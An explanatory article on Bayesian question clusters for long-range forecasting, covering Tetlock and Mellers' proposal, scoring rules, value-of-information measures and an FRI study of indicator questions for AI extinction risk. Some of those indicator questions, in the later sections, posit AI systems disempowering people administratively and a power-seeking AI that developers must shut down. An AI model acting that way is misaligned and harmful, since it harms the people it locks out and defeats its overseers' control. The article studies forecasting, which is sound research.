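# Bayesian question clusters for long-range forecasting

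## Why long-range questions cannot be scored, and what Tetlock and Mellers proposed

A Bayesian question cluster is a set of short-range forecasting questions whose answers bear on a long-range one. The long-range question, such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, is called the *ultimate question*, and the short-range ones are called *indicator questions*. Each indicator question has a clear yes-or-no answer that should shift the forecast on the ultimate question at least a little. "Bayesian" refers to Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

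The idea comes from the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania. Between 2011 and 2015 they led the winning team in a US government forecasting competition and found good evidence that some people can forecast world events up to about a year ahead. But many of the most important questions take far longer than a year to settle.

### How a forecasting tournament works

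In a forecasting tournament, many people assign probabilities to the same future events, and the organisers score their accuracy. Ordinary punditry is too vague to score. A columnist may write that a policy "could" provoke a backlash, but *A Short Course in Superforecasting, Class I* (Tetlock, 2015) points out that people take "could" and "might" to mean anything from about 10% to about 85%, so no outcome can count against such a forecast. Tournament organisers instead ask about a definite event with a deadline, such as whether the euro will fall below $1.20 in the next year, and fix in advance the criteria for resolving the question as yes or no.

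The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, give it as

2 × (1 − f)²

where f is the probability that the forecaster gave to the answer that turned out to be correct. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. Someone who says 70% and sees the event happen scores 2 × 0.3² = 0.18. If the event does not happen, f is 30% and the score is 2 × 0.7² = 0.98. Saying 50% always earns 0.5.

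Forecasters also get their best expected score under this formula by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports it can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. Reporting 90% instead worsens the expected score to 0.50, the same as reporting 50%.

The score on a single question depends mostly on luck, so organisers average scores over many questions. To get a good average, a forecaster needs both calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as they predict, so that about 70% of the events they rate at 70% happen. They discriminate well if they give much higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster who only ever says 60% or 40% can be perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts are not very informative.

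### What the Good Judgment Project showed

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored the competition. Over four years it put about 500 questions to rival research teams, on subjects such as the Syrian civil war and Greece's place in the eurozone. The average question took about 100 days to resolve. Tetlock and Mellers' team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers. IARPA had hoped that a team might beat the plain average of the crowd by 20% in the first year, rising to 50% in the fourth. According to Tetlock (2015), *A Short Course in Superforecasting, Class II*, the project passed the fourth-year target in its first year and in every year after.

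It did so by picking good forecasters, giving them about an hour of training in probability, putting them in teams and combining their forecasts with an algorithm that gave more weight to people with strong records. The top 2% became known as superforecasters. They scored 30–40% better than the whole pool, and Tetlock reported that they could forecast events 400 days ahead about as well as ordinary participants could forecast events 80 days ahead.

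The project's best forecasts were about a third better than those from a prediction market (a betting exchange on future events) whose traders were intelligence analysts with classified information. This result is often repeated, but *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making*, a review of this research, attributes most of that gap to how the project combined its forecasts.

Tetlock was partly complimenting Mellers when he described the division of labour in the project: "Barb does the deep scientific work and I do the public relations." Mellers worked with the statistician Lyle Ungar and others on the algorithms for combining forecasts. She also spent years looking for a self-rating of confidence or expertise that would predict a person's accuracy on a given question, and found almost nothing. This is a problem for long-range forecasting, where audiences often have only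 a forecaster's confident manner to judge by.

### Where scoring fails

There is some evidence that the skill extends a little beyond a year. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* describes a tournament run by the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, with an average horizon of 521 days, which again found a small group who were clearly better than the rest. There is little evidence for longer horizons. In Tetlock's earlier studies, expert accuracy declined toward chance at about five years. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere cites a more encouraging result from a 2023 paper, in which experts who had forecast "slow-motion variables" in world politics 25 years ahead achieved a Brier score of 0.07. But things that change slowly are presumably the easiest to forecast at that range, and AI does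 not change slowly.

Forecasts of human extinction by 2100 cannot be usefully scored. Suppose one forecaster gives a probability of 1% and another gives 10%. If humanity survives, they will score 0.0002 and 0.02, a small gap on a single question, and nobody will know these scores until the end of the century. If humanity does not survive, nobody will be there to calculate them. Forecasters improve by checking their predictions against outcomes and adjusting, which they cannot do with this question.

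Rare disasters also make complacent forecasters look good. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance each year of a pandemic or some other catastrophe. On average, 50 years will pass before one happens, and until then, forecasters who say roughly 0% will have better records than those who correctly say 2%.

Tournaments can ask shorter-range questions instead, but often nobody much cares about the answers. Tetlock calls this the trade-off between rigor and relevance. A rigorous question resolves on a known date with no room for argument, while a relevant one addresses the central issue in a big debate, such as whether the eurozone is stable or what Putin intends. IARPA asked about Spanish bond yields, which resolve cleanly, but a finance minister would learn only a little from them about the future of the euro. Tetlock admitted that critics could compare first-generation tournaments to the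 drunk who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there.

Most of the big questions in that 2015 discussion were too vague to score. Extinction, by contrast, is about as definite as an outcome can be, though people might argue over whether AI had caused it. The problem with extinction questions is the long wait for an answer. Karger and colleagues write that rigorous answers to the most policy-relevant questions may take decades, and by then it may be too late to act on them.

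### The proposal

Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner proposed "Bayesian question clustering" as a way around this in their book *Superforecasting* (2015). They compared it to pointillist painting, in which many dots that each show little on their own together form a picture.

The same year Tetlock gave an example in a class for scientists and technologists run by the website Edge. The big question was whether China would become more aggressive. No tournament could score that, but Tetlock listed smaller matters that forecasters could follow:

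- attempts to block US naval forces in part of the Western Pacific
- a clash with Japan around contested islands in the East China Sea
- fishing rights in the South China Sea
- moves against the Philippines at the Second Thomas Shoal
- sales of military drones
- Chinese defence spending

With a threshold and a deadline, each of these becomes an ordinary tournament question. Forecasters give probabilities, the questions resolve over the next year or two, and the pattern of answers should support a more pessimistic or a more optimistic view of Chinese intentions.

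Margaret Levi, a political scientist in the audience, objected that each event might have its own local cause, so a run of them need not mean the country was becoming more aggressive. Tetlock agreed, and said the answers only shift the probabilities. This leaves open how far the probabilities should shift, and a cluster is not much use until someone works that out.

Tetlock was discussing indicators of AI progress as early as March 2016, when he advised Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker trying to improve its own forecasting. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Philip Tetlock, March 8, 2016* (2016), he suggested that staff write down what they would expect to see in the near term if AI were moving fast enough to disrupt labour markets. Examples included new feats like the Go-playing program AlphaGo's victory, or driverless Ubers by the end of 2017. Luke Muehlhauser, a research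 analyst who took part in the conversation, shared Tetlock's appeal for indicators with a wider public that year in a post titled *Tetlock wants suggestions for strong AI signposts*. "Strong AI" roughly means AI with the general abilities of a human.

For one early cluster of this kind, experts in 2015 nominated signs that AI was on course to upend white-collar work by 2040 or 2050. Tetlock went through them in EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*. The signs were an AlphaGo win over the world champion in 2016, driverless Ubers taking paying passengers in Las Vegas in 2018, a medical version of IBM's Watson diagnosing better than the best doctors in 2018, half of US accounting jobs automated by 2020, and robotics spending above $155 billion in 2020. Tetlock thought AlphaGo's win made the scenario slightly more likely, but before the 2020 deadlines he judged overall that this future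 was coming more slowly than some people had expected. None of the signs concerned large language models, whose rise, as Sempere notes, observers in general failed to predict, so forecasters could not use the cluster to update on that development.

Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic argued in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (*Science*, 2017) that tournaments could make political debates less polarised by holding the participants to account. They conceded that "the specificity required to make questions rigorously resolvable precludes asking 'big' questions". In an August 2017 paper for IARPA, Tetlock proposed new tournaments to produce clusters of short-term questions that could "collectively tip the scales of plausibility in high-stakes debates".

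Mellers co-wrote the *Science* article, but not the book, the IARPA paper or the 2022 report by Karger and colleagues. Her clearest contribution is the research on forecasting tournaments that the proposal builds on. The question clusters seem to be mainly Tetlock's idea.

### Early warning as the goal

Tetlock returned to the subject in 2022 with Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and Pavel Atanasov of the research firm Pytho. They wanted the next generation of tournaments to reward people for finding early-warning indicators as well as for accurate forecasts. In a good set, they said, each indicator should correlate strongly with the long-run outcome and weakly with the other indicators, so that each one adds new information.

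Tetlock and Mellers also wrote that past tournaments suggest the people who contribute most to work on existential risk are less likely to be "long-view visionaries" than "short-range belief updaters", whose revised forecasts guide a series of small policy adjustments. If this is right, our inability to forecast to 2100 matters less, because a society that repeatedly notices trouble two years ahead may do nearly as well as one that could see that far.

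The Good Judgment Project gives this claim some support, since Mellers found that forecasters' accuracy was strongly related to how often they updated. But those forecasters were updating on questions with deadlines a few months away. The claim also assumes that there will be warning signs before the danger arrives, and that two years is enough time to respond. That seems plausible for a slow build-up to war, but it is one of the main points in dispute about AI.

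Karger and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew how fast the link between an early indicator and a distant outcome fades, and that there was no objective check on the experts who choose the indicators. As a partial remedy, they proposed reciprocal scoring, in which teams of strong forecasters predict the median forecast of another such team and learn within days how close they came. This gives quick feedback on questions about 2100, but it measures only how well a team predicts another team's opinions, and both teams can make the same mistake.

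### Turning answers into a forecast

Most clusters in practical use leave readers to combine the individual forecasts using their own judgment. Good Judgment Inc, the company that carries on the project's work, builds clusters for business clients. In the magazine Luckbox, its chief executive, Warren Hatch, described a cluster covering electric car sales, hydrogen vehicles, the growth of the Starlink satellite service and the regulation of social media. Hatch wrote that aggregating such probabilities produces a comprehensive forecast on the strategic question, but he gave no rule for doing it, so a client gets good short-range forecasts but only a general impression of the answer to the strategic question.

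*Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, used a more mechanical method. It broke three scenarios for 2025 down into trends, such as rising US-China tensions, and chose measurable quantities for each trend. A crowd then forecast these quantities, and each forecast was compared with a projection of past data. For US-China trade in 2021, one of four measures of tension, the crowd's forecast was $142 billion below the projection. Dividing that by the width of the projection's confidence interval, $156 billion, gives a departure of 0.9. The departures for the other three measures were 1.1, 0.5 and 0, and the average of all four is 0.6.

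The number is easy to compute but hard to interpret. It indicates that the crowd expects tensions to run above trend, but not how much likelier any scenario has become. The weights are also subjective. Page and colleagues show that giving trade half the total weight raises the number from 0.6 to 0.8.

Page and colleagues chose not to average again across trends because they feared magnifying errors, and their figures support that choice. The only measure of remote work had a departure of 5.2, far larger than any other. With a simple average across trends, the top-ranked scenario would therefore have been a booming AI industry with a remote, global workforce and easing US-China tensions. Page and colleagues interpreted the same data as evidence against that scenario.

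The more demanding approach ties each indicator to the ultimate question with stated conditional probabilities, which are probabilities for one event given that another has or has not happened. Tetlock sketched it in 2015 when a listener asked how the pieces of a cluster fit together. For each of two views of the world, a forecaster estimates how likely the indicator would be if that view were correct. The ratio of the two estimates is the likelihood ratio.

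Suppose, using invented numbers for the China cluster, that a forecaster gives a 30% chance that China is becoming more aggressive. The forecaster puts the chance of a clash with Japan within the year at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't. A clash would therefore have a likelihood ratio of 2, doubling the odds from 3:7 to 6:7 and raising the forecast from 30% to 46%. A year without a clash would lower it only to 28%. The forecaster commits to both figures before anything happens, and critics can dispute them one at a time.

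Tetlock later presented a cluster of this type on whether autonomous robotic warfare would be widespread by 2025. Subject-matter experts had assigned a likelihood ratio of 2.0 to an unmanned combat aircraft beating a human pilot in a simulated dogfight by 2020, and 2.5 to a walking robot completing an army navigation course without a tether. In the EA Global conversation, Tetlock would not vouch for these ratios. He said that subject-matter experts in general were good at generating questions, but that he was less sure about their answers.

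## How an indicator's answer changes a long-range forecast

Instead of likelihood ratios like the ones Tetlock presented, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a research group whose members include Tetlock and Karger, asks forecasters for probabilities. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, collected three from each forecaster:

- P(U), the probability that the ultimate question resolves yes
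- P(c), the probability that the indicator question resolves yes
- P(U|c), the probability that the ultimate question resolves yes if the indicator question does

These are enough to work out the fourth number, P(U|not c), which is the forecast if the indicator resolves no.

### The update formula

The ultimate event can happen either with the indicator event or without it, so

P(U) = P(c) × P(U|c) + [1 − P(c)] × P(U|not c)

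Rearranging gives

P(U|not c) = [P(U) − P(c) × P(U|c)] / [1 − P(c)]

Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, a 30% chance that the indicator resolves yes, and a 2% chance of extinction if it does. A yes would double the forecast from 1% to 2%, which is a relative risk of 2. The chance of both a yes and extinction is 30% × 2% = 0.6%, which leaves a 0.4% chance of both a no and extinction. Since the chance of a no is 70%, a no would lower the forecast to 0.4% / 70% ≈ 0.57%.

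By the first equation, the current forecast equals the average of the two updated forecasts, weighted by how likely each is. A forecaster who expects the next answer to raise the forecast on average must therefore already think the risk is higher than the number they gave. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report such a case in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. A sceptic about AI risk, who had started at 0.000001%, saw a roughly 50% chance that the next seven years would change the forecast, almost certainly upwards. The sceptic then thought that "maybe that means my forecast is too low", and that it should be ten times higher.

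The same rule limits the probability a forecaster can give to a large revision. Someone who gives an outcome a 0.1% chance cannot consistently put more than a 10% chance on later raising that forecast to 1% or more. If an indicator event c occurs, the forecast P(U) becomes P(U|c), which is at most P(U)/P(c), so an event with a 50% chance can at most double the forecast.

This limit is also the coherence condition. P(c) × P(U|c) is the chance that both the indicator event and extinction happen, so it cannot exceed P(U), the chance of extinction overall. If the invented forecaster had said 5% instead of 2%, the chance of both would be 1.5%, more than the 1% given for extinction overall, and the formula would return a forecast of −0.7%. FRI's survey software prompted respondents to revise answers like these.

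Coherent answers can still give an unreliable forecast. If the invented forecaster raises P(U|c) from 3% to 3.3%, the calculated forecast after a no falls tenfold, from 0.14% to 0.014%, but few people can tell 3% from 3.3% when thinking about the year 2100.

### What an answer is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strong a piece of evidence would be, but not how likely the forecaster is to get it. The value of information (VOI) combines the two. It starts from entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, a test of the indicator questions that language models propose, define the entropy of a probability p as

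H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The unit is the bit. A 50% forecast has an entropy of 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. Entropy falls to 0.469 bits at 10%, 0.081 at 1% and 0.011 at 0.1%, and reaches zero when the forecaster is certain. VOI is the current entropy minus the entropy the forecaster expects to have after learning the answer:

VOI = H(P(U)) − P(c) × H(P(U|c)) − [1 − P(c)] × H(P(U|not c))

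For the invented forecaster, this is 0.0808 − 0.3 × 0.1414 − 0.7 × 0.0508, or about 0.0028 bits.

If forecasts are coherent, an indicator's value of information (VOI) is never negative, and it is zero when the answer would not change the long-range forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data, a sceptic with the alias Eve put the risk from AI at 3% and would stay at 3% if AI played a large part in damaging cyberattacks by 2030. The VOI of that question is therefore zero for Eve, however likely the attacks are.

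McCaslin and colleagues reach VOI by another route, through the log score. Like the Brier score, this is a measure of accuracy, but it uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the correct answer. Suppose an answer moves the forecast from p to q, and q is the right probability given that answer. The expected gain in log score from reporting q instead of p is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

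KL(q‖p) = q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

Averaged over the two possible answers, this equals VOI. To see why, expand the logarithms:

KL(q‖p) = −H(q) − q log₂ p − (1 − q) log₂(1 − p)

The updated forecasts q average to p, so averaging turns the last two terms into −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is H(p). The total is H(p) minus the average of H(q), as in the definition of VOI.

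The two measures can give different results for the same answer. One superforecaster in FRI's survey put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.1%. The forecaster gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be preventing many people from voting, moving freely or accessing their money, and a 10% chance of extinction if that happened.

| Answer | Chance | New forecast | Fall in entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
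|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.5% | 10% | −0.4576 | 0.5289 |
| No | 99.5% | 0.05% | 0.0052 | 0.0002 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.0029 | 0.0029 |

A yes would make this forecaster much less certain, because 10% is closer to 50% than 0.1% is. Entropy would rise, even though the forecaster had learned a great deal. In a footnote, McCaslin and colleagues mistakenly equate the two measures for a yes answer alone, but this does not affect their VOI figures. Dai and colleagues treat them as separate estimates that agree on average, and prefer KL divergence partly because it is never negative.

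### Comparing forecasters who start from different risks

The superforecaster's VOI of 0.0029 bits is almost the same as the invented forecaster's 0.0028. But the superforecaster began with much less uncertainty. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divide VOI by the most that anyone with the same P(U) could learn. An infallible crystal ball would remove all the uncertainty, so the maximum is H(P(U)), and the percent-of-maximum VOI is

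POM VOI = VOI / H(P(U))

This ratio is 0.0029/0.0114, or about 25%, for the superforecaster and 0.0028/0.0808, or about 3.5%, for the invented forecaster. Both expect to learn about the same number of bits, but the superforecaster started with only about a seventh as much uncertainty.

The superforecaster gives the event only a 0.5% chance, but it can account for a quarter of their uncertainty because it would occur in half of the futures that end in extinction. By their numbers, the chance of both the event and extinction is 0.5% × 10% = 0.05%, which is half of the total risk. The event would occur in under 0.5% of the other futures, so its likelihood ratio is about 111. The invented forecaster's indicator would occur in 60% of the extinction futures but also in 30% of the rest, so its likelihood ratio is only 2.

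High scores of this kind are fragile. If the superforecaster had said 5% instead of 10%, POM VOI would have dropped from 25% to about 10%. Over 90% of the VOI also comes from a yes answer, which will probably never occur. The much more likely no would only move the forecast from 0.1% to 0.05%.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. KL divergence alone ranks the two moves the other way, at about 0.0006 bits for the first and 0.0048 for the second. Dividing by the starting entropy puts the first move ahead, at 4.9% against 0.8%. POM VOI, which makes this division, is therefore the better choice for finding what would change a sceptic's mind. But even 25% of a very small uncertainty is very small, so VOI itself is the better measure of how much there is to learn in total.

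### Whether an answer would settle a disagreement

An indicator can be informative to two people without bringing them any closer together. FRI measures the expected change in their disagreement with the value of discrimination (VOD), which takes four steps to calculate:

1. Work out what each person would gain in log score by switching to the other's forecast if the other were right, and add the two gains. This sum of two KL divergences is the current disagreement.
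2. Do the same for the forecasts the two would hold after a yes, and again for those they would hold after a no.
3. Average the two results, using a compromise between the two people's values of P(c). FRI converts each value to odds, multiplies them and takes the square root.
4. Subtract this expected disagreement from the current one.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate VOD with two imaginary forecasters, Alice and Bob, and the question of whether anyone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the general abilities of a human. Alice is 99% sure that someone will, and gives a 60% chance of disaster whether or not AGI is built. Bob puts both AGI and disaster at 1%, but would raise his forecast for disaster to 60% if AGI were built.

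The second pair in the table are real participants, under the aliases Vincent and Stella. Their indicator was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Vincent saw such growth as a sign of AI powerful enough to be dangerous. Stella pointed out that the question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so a yes would mean people had managed to control very powerful systems.

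| | Alice and Bob | Vincent and Stella |
|---|---|---|
| Current forecasts | 60% and 1% | 30% and 10% |
| Current disagreement (bits) | 4.26 | 0.39 |
| Compromise chance of a yes | 50% | 43% |
| Forecasts after a yes | 60% and 60% | 60% and 1% |
| Disagreement after a yes | 0 | 4.26 |
| Forecasts after a no | 60% and 0.4% | 13.9% and 19.8% |
| Disagreement after a no | 5.08 | 0.04 |
| Expected disagreement | 2.54 | 1.86 |
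| VOD | 1.71 | −1.47 |

(Rosenberg and colleagues give Alice and Bob's VOD as 0.52, which is the same quantity in base-10 logarithms.)

FRI calls an indicator with a positive VOD a convergent crux and one with a negative VOD a divergent crux. The boom indicator has a negative VOD for Vincent and Stella because they would draw opposite conclusions from a boom. Their forecasts are fairly close now but would be far apart if it happened.

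The compromise in step 3 can affect VOD a lot. Alice is nearly certain of a yes and Bob of a no, so neither believes the 50% used in the calculation. Using Bob's own 1% probability of a yes would give an expected disagreement of 5.03 bits and a VOD of −0.78, which means Bob expects the answer to increase their disagreement. VOD also doesn't measure accuracy, since two people can converge on a wrong forecast.

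### Combining several indicators

The effect of each indicator on its own does not determine the combined effect of several. Suppose P(U) is 1%, and a yes on either of two indicators alone would raise it to 2%. If both resolve yes, the right forecast depends on how the indicators are related.

Suppose first that the two answers are independent given U and also given not-U, so once a forecaster knows whether extinction will happen, learning one answer doesn't help predict the other. The forecaster can then multiply the likelihood ratios. Moving from 1% to 2% takes the odds from 1:99 to 2:98, a likelihood ratio of about 2.02. Applying that ratio twice to the original odds gives about 4:97, or a forecast of about 4%.

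If the second indicator repeats the first, perhaps because both questions would resolve on the same incident, a second yes leaves the forecast at 2%. Yes answers to five independent indicators of this strength would raise the forecast from 1% to 25%, while yes answers to five versions of the same indicator would raise it only to 2%. This is why Karger and colleagues wanted indicators that correlate weakly with one another.

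Other combinations fall outside this range. Two developments, such as a powerful new capability and the failure of the safeguards against it, might be far more dangerous together than either is alone. In other cases, one development might cancel out the effect of the other.

For the same reason, the VOI of a group of indicators is not simply the sum of their individual VOIs. Someone who builds a cluster from the ten questions with the highest VOI may end up with ten versions of the same question.

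To allow for every possible relationship, a forecaster has to consider each combination of answers. With n yes-or-no questions there are 2ⁿ scenarios (16 for four questions, 1,024 for ten), and each needs its own probability and its own forecast of U. FRI had superforecasters do this for four indicators, using a spreadsheet that showed them the P(U) their answers implied.

Conditional trees display such scenarios as branches. They are a simple form of Bayesian network, a diagram whose links show which events depend directly on which others. Leaving out links reduces the number of probabilities a forecaster must estimate. If ten indicators are all independent given U and given not-U, the forecaster needs only 21: P(U), and the chance of each indicator event with and without extinction. The full set of scenarios requires 2,047. But every missing link is an assumption, and if it is wrong, the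 error can be as large as the gap between 2% and 25%.

### Links that are not causal

An indicator can be useful without causing or preventing the ultimate event. McCaslin and colleagues did not restrict their trees to causal links. Rosenberg and colleagues judged from their participants' written explanations that most treated the indicator as a clue to what kind of world they would be living in and did not try to isolate its own effect.

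That is fine for early warning, but it can badly mislead anyone choosing a policy. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of new AI regulations in the United States, which might reduce the risk. A forecaster could still reasonably become more worried on hearing that they had passed, because alarming developments in AI may have led legislators to act.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of turning out to be dangerous, and legislators pass the regulations with 80% probability if it does and 10% if it doesn't. The regulations reduce the risk of extinction in both cases, from 5% to 4% if AI is dangerous and from 0.3% to 0.2% if it isn't. But the forecast risk is 2.7% if they pass and 0.55% if they don't, because they pass mainly when AI is dangerous. A legislator who took this difference to be the law's effect would vote against it. The right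 comparison is between passing the regulations whatever happens, which gives a risk of 0.96%, and never passing them, which gives 1.24%.

A similar mistake is to try to change the indicator itself. If superforecasters' growing worry about AI is a sign of danger, talking them out of it would change the indicator without reducing the danger. FRI's plan for forecasting projects therefore includes a separate policy stage, in which experts and skilled forecasters predict how much each proposed measure would reduce the risk and what it would cost.

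## Finding indicator questions for AI extinction risk

People have to think of indicator questions before value-of-information formulas can rank them. Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues looked for indicators of AI risk by interviewing people who had thought hard about it. Their ultimate question was whether the human population would fall below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause.

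### The interviews

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters. Most of the experts worked on AI safety or AI governance, and the researchers found them through their funder and their own contacts. Thirteen of the 21 experts put the risk of extinction above 10% and only one put it below 1%, whereas the median expert in an earlier FRI tournament had said 3%. The researchers added the three superforecasters, who all put the risk below 10%, to represent people who saw less danger.

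Each interview lasted about an hour. Interviewees first gave their forecast of extinction. They then brainstormed events that they thought had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, often 2030, and that would raise their forecast a lot. They picked the best one and gave a new forecast assuming it had happened. Most then did the same for one or two later dates, such as 2050 and 2070, producing a series of increasingly strong warning signs. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

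Fifteen of the experts named signs related to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Ten named concrete harms, such as deaths or financial damage. The interviewers noticed that people tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events over more likely but less dramatic ones, and thought their interviewing technique might have encouraged this.

### From an idea to resolution criteria

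A team at FRI turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 questions, some without full resolution criteria. The team tried to preserve each idea's meaning. It also adjusted thresholds and dropped conditions where the answer would otherwise have been too predictable to be informative.

One expert imagined a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people "out of control of their own destiny" in some area of administration, for example by putting them on a blacklist. In the expert's version this causes significant harm and the response is inadequate. The finished question, "administrative disempowerment", resolves yes if AI systems do at least one of these things by 2030:

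- keep at least 1% of a country's population from a non-trivial part of their money for a year, or freeze domestic assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP for as long
- stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from voting in a national election
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of a country's residents for three months
- restrict access to the internet, or to legal parts of it, for more than 10% of a population for three months
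- legally restrict more than 5% of a country's citizens from certain housing or jobs for a year

Felony convictions already bar about 2.5% of voting-age Americans from voting, half the threshold. British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/20 for reasons linked to possible financial crime. If each account belonged to a different person, that was about 1.2% of the population, so an automated fraud system could produce a yes resolution if the freezes lasted a year.

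The criteria therefore cover events far from what the expert had in mind. A government that used AI to censor the web for a tenth of its citizens would count, even if the AI did exactly what the government wanted. The question writers also left out the expert's assumption that the response would be inadequate, which makes it less clear whether the event should raise or lower the forecast. When the Forecasting Research Institute published a summary of the study, a reader, Will Aldred, asked why a warning shot should raise the forecast, since it might frighten governments into acting. The institute replied that only four to six experts had rated each question, and that they might not expect this kind of warning to provoke a useful reaction.

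### Narrowing down the list

A careful rating takes about 20 minutes, so McCaslin and colleagues first shortened the list of questions. Eight superforecasters gave quick forecasts, spending about a minute on each question. In place of the experts, five of the researchers' colleagues and collaborators who knew the experts' views well guessed which questions the experts would find informative. The researchers kept eleven questions, including two drawn at random from those in the bottom half for both groups, and later restored two they had dropped.

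The same eight superforecasters then rated the questions carefully. They had already spent a long time debating AI risk in FRI's adversarial collaboration. Eleven concerned experts also took part, but each saw only three or six questions.

The quick round was a poor filter. For questions due by 2030, the colleagues' guesses correlated strongly and negatively with the experts' ratings. One of the questions from the bottom half, about AI systems that buy goods autonomously, came second among the experts' 2030 questions.

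The superforecasters were not much better at predicting their own later ratings. Across the 2030 questions, the correlation between their quick and careful ratings was 0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. In the quick round, they all gave zero value to a question about whether revenue from deep learning (the technique behind modern AI) would double every two years, but in the careful round it ranked second. For questions due in 2050 or later, the correlation was 0.99, but this probably reflects one person who gave the same question a very high rating both times.

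### What each group found informative

The superforecasters' average forecast of extinction was 0.25%, and the experts' was 16.8%. The table gives the average ratings for seven of the questions. POM VOI is the share of a forecaster's uncertainty that they expect the answer to remove.

| Indicator | Due by | Super­forecasters' relative risk | Super­forecasters' POM VOI | Experts' relative risk | Experts' POM VOI |
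|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffectual | 2050 | 23.2 | 6.34% | – | – |
| Administrative disempowerment | 2030 | 13.4 | 3.55% | 1.9 | 1.26% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years | 2030 | 2.5 | 1.68% | 1.2 | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI | 2050 | 2.4 | 1.59% | 1.4 | 3.00% |
| Specialists judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.9 | 1.37% | 0.8 | 0.18% |
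| AI spending is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 1.3 | 0.54% | 4.2 | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.8 | 0.37% | 1.5 | 14.71% |

The superforecasters' top two questions both describe concrete harm. The question about mass deaths, which the experts did not rate, resolves yes only if AI kills more than a million people within a year without any human intending it, and a panel then judges that the world's response has cut the chance of a repeat by less than 10%. Such an event would understandably change a sceptic's mind, but the warning would come very late.

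The experts gave their highest rating to a question asking whether there would be no aligned AGI by 2070. A yes would make the experts more worried on average but the superforecasters slightly less worried. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took a yes to mean that nobody had built AGI of any kind. A yes covers both that fairly safe world and one with only misaligned AGI, and the experts and superforecasters seem to have had different worlds in mind.

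This question also cannot resolve yes until 2070. The experts in general found the later questions much more informative, with an average POM VOI of 5.9%, against 0.63% for those due by 2030. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time (p = .043), and the result held after removing any one question or expert. The method is supposed to provide answers soon, but the people most worried about AI may learn rather little from it in the next few years.

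The averages also hide large differences between individuals. The superforecasters' 3.55% for disempowerment comes mostly from the person described earlier, whose POM VOI was 25%. The other seven averaged about 0.5%. The average relative risk of 13.4 combines that person's relative risk of 100 with an average of about 1 from the others, so a typical superforecaster would hardly change their forecast.

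The experts' 14.71% has a similar problem. Someone who gave the experts' average answers on aligned AGI (a 16.8% risk of extinction, a 46% chance of a yes and a relative risk of 1.5) would have a POM VOI of only about 5%, so some experts must have expected much larger changes than these averages suggest. No difference between two questions was statistically significant in either group, so the exact order in the table means little.

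### Were the interviews worth the trouble?

McCaslin and colleagues compared their 13 questions with ten from Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where the public forecasts future events. They picked mostly popular questions. The ten included whether a large language model would beat a top grandmaster at chess, and whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the alignment of superintelligence.

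The superforecasters rated both sets, and nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions due by about 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025). For later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but chance could more easily explain that difference (p = .10).

Even without the rating from the one superforecaster who scored disempowerment so highly, the published averages for 2030 still give a ratio of about 6.5. But only seven or eight people rated each question, and all of them were sceptical about AI risk. The experts rated just two of the platform questions. One was whether a machine would match graduate students in a test of general intelligence before 2040, and they gave it a POM VOI of 4.19%, more than they gave any of the 2030 interview questions.

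The comparison also favoured the interview questions because several had been selected for their high ratings from the same superforecasters in the quick round, while the platform questions had not been screened this way. A fairer study would have filtered both sets in the same way or drawn from both at random. The researchers chose only one 2030 interview question at random, about autonomous purchasing. It scored 0.02%, below the platform average of about 0.12%. This question came from the bottom half, so it is not typical either, but it shows that an hour-long interview with an expert can produce a weak question.

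For the 2030 questions, this head start may not have mattered much, because the quick ratings barely predicted the careful ones. But if people's ratings can change so much in two months, another careful round might also have produced a different result.

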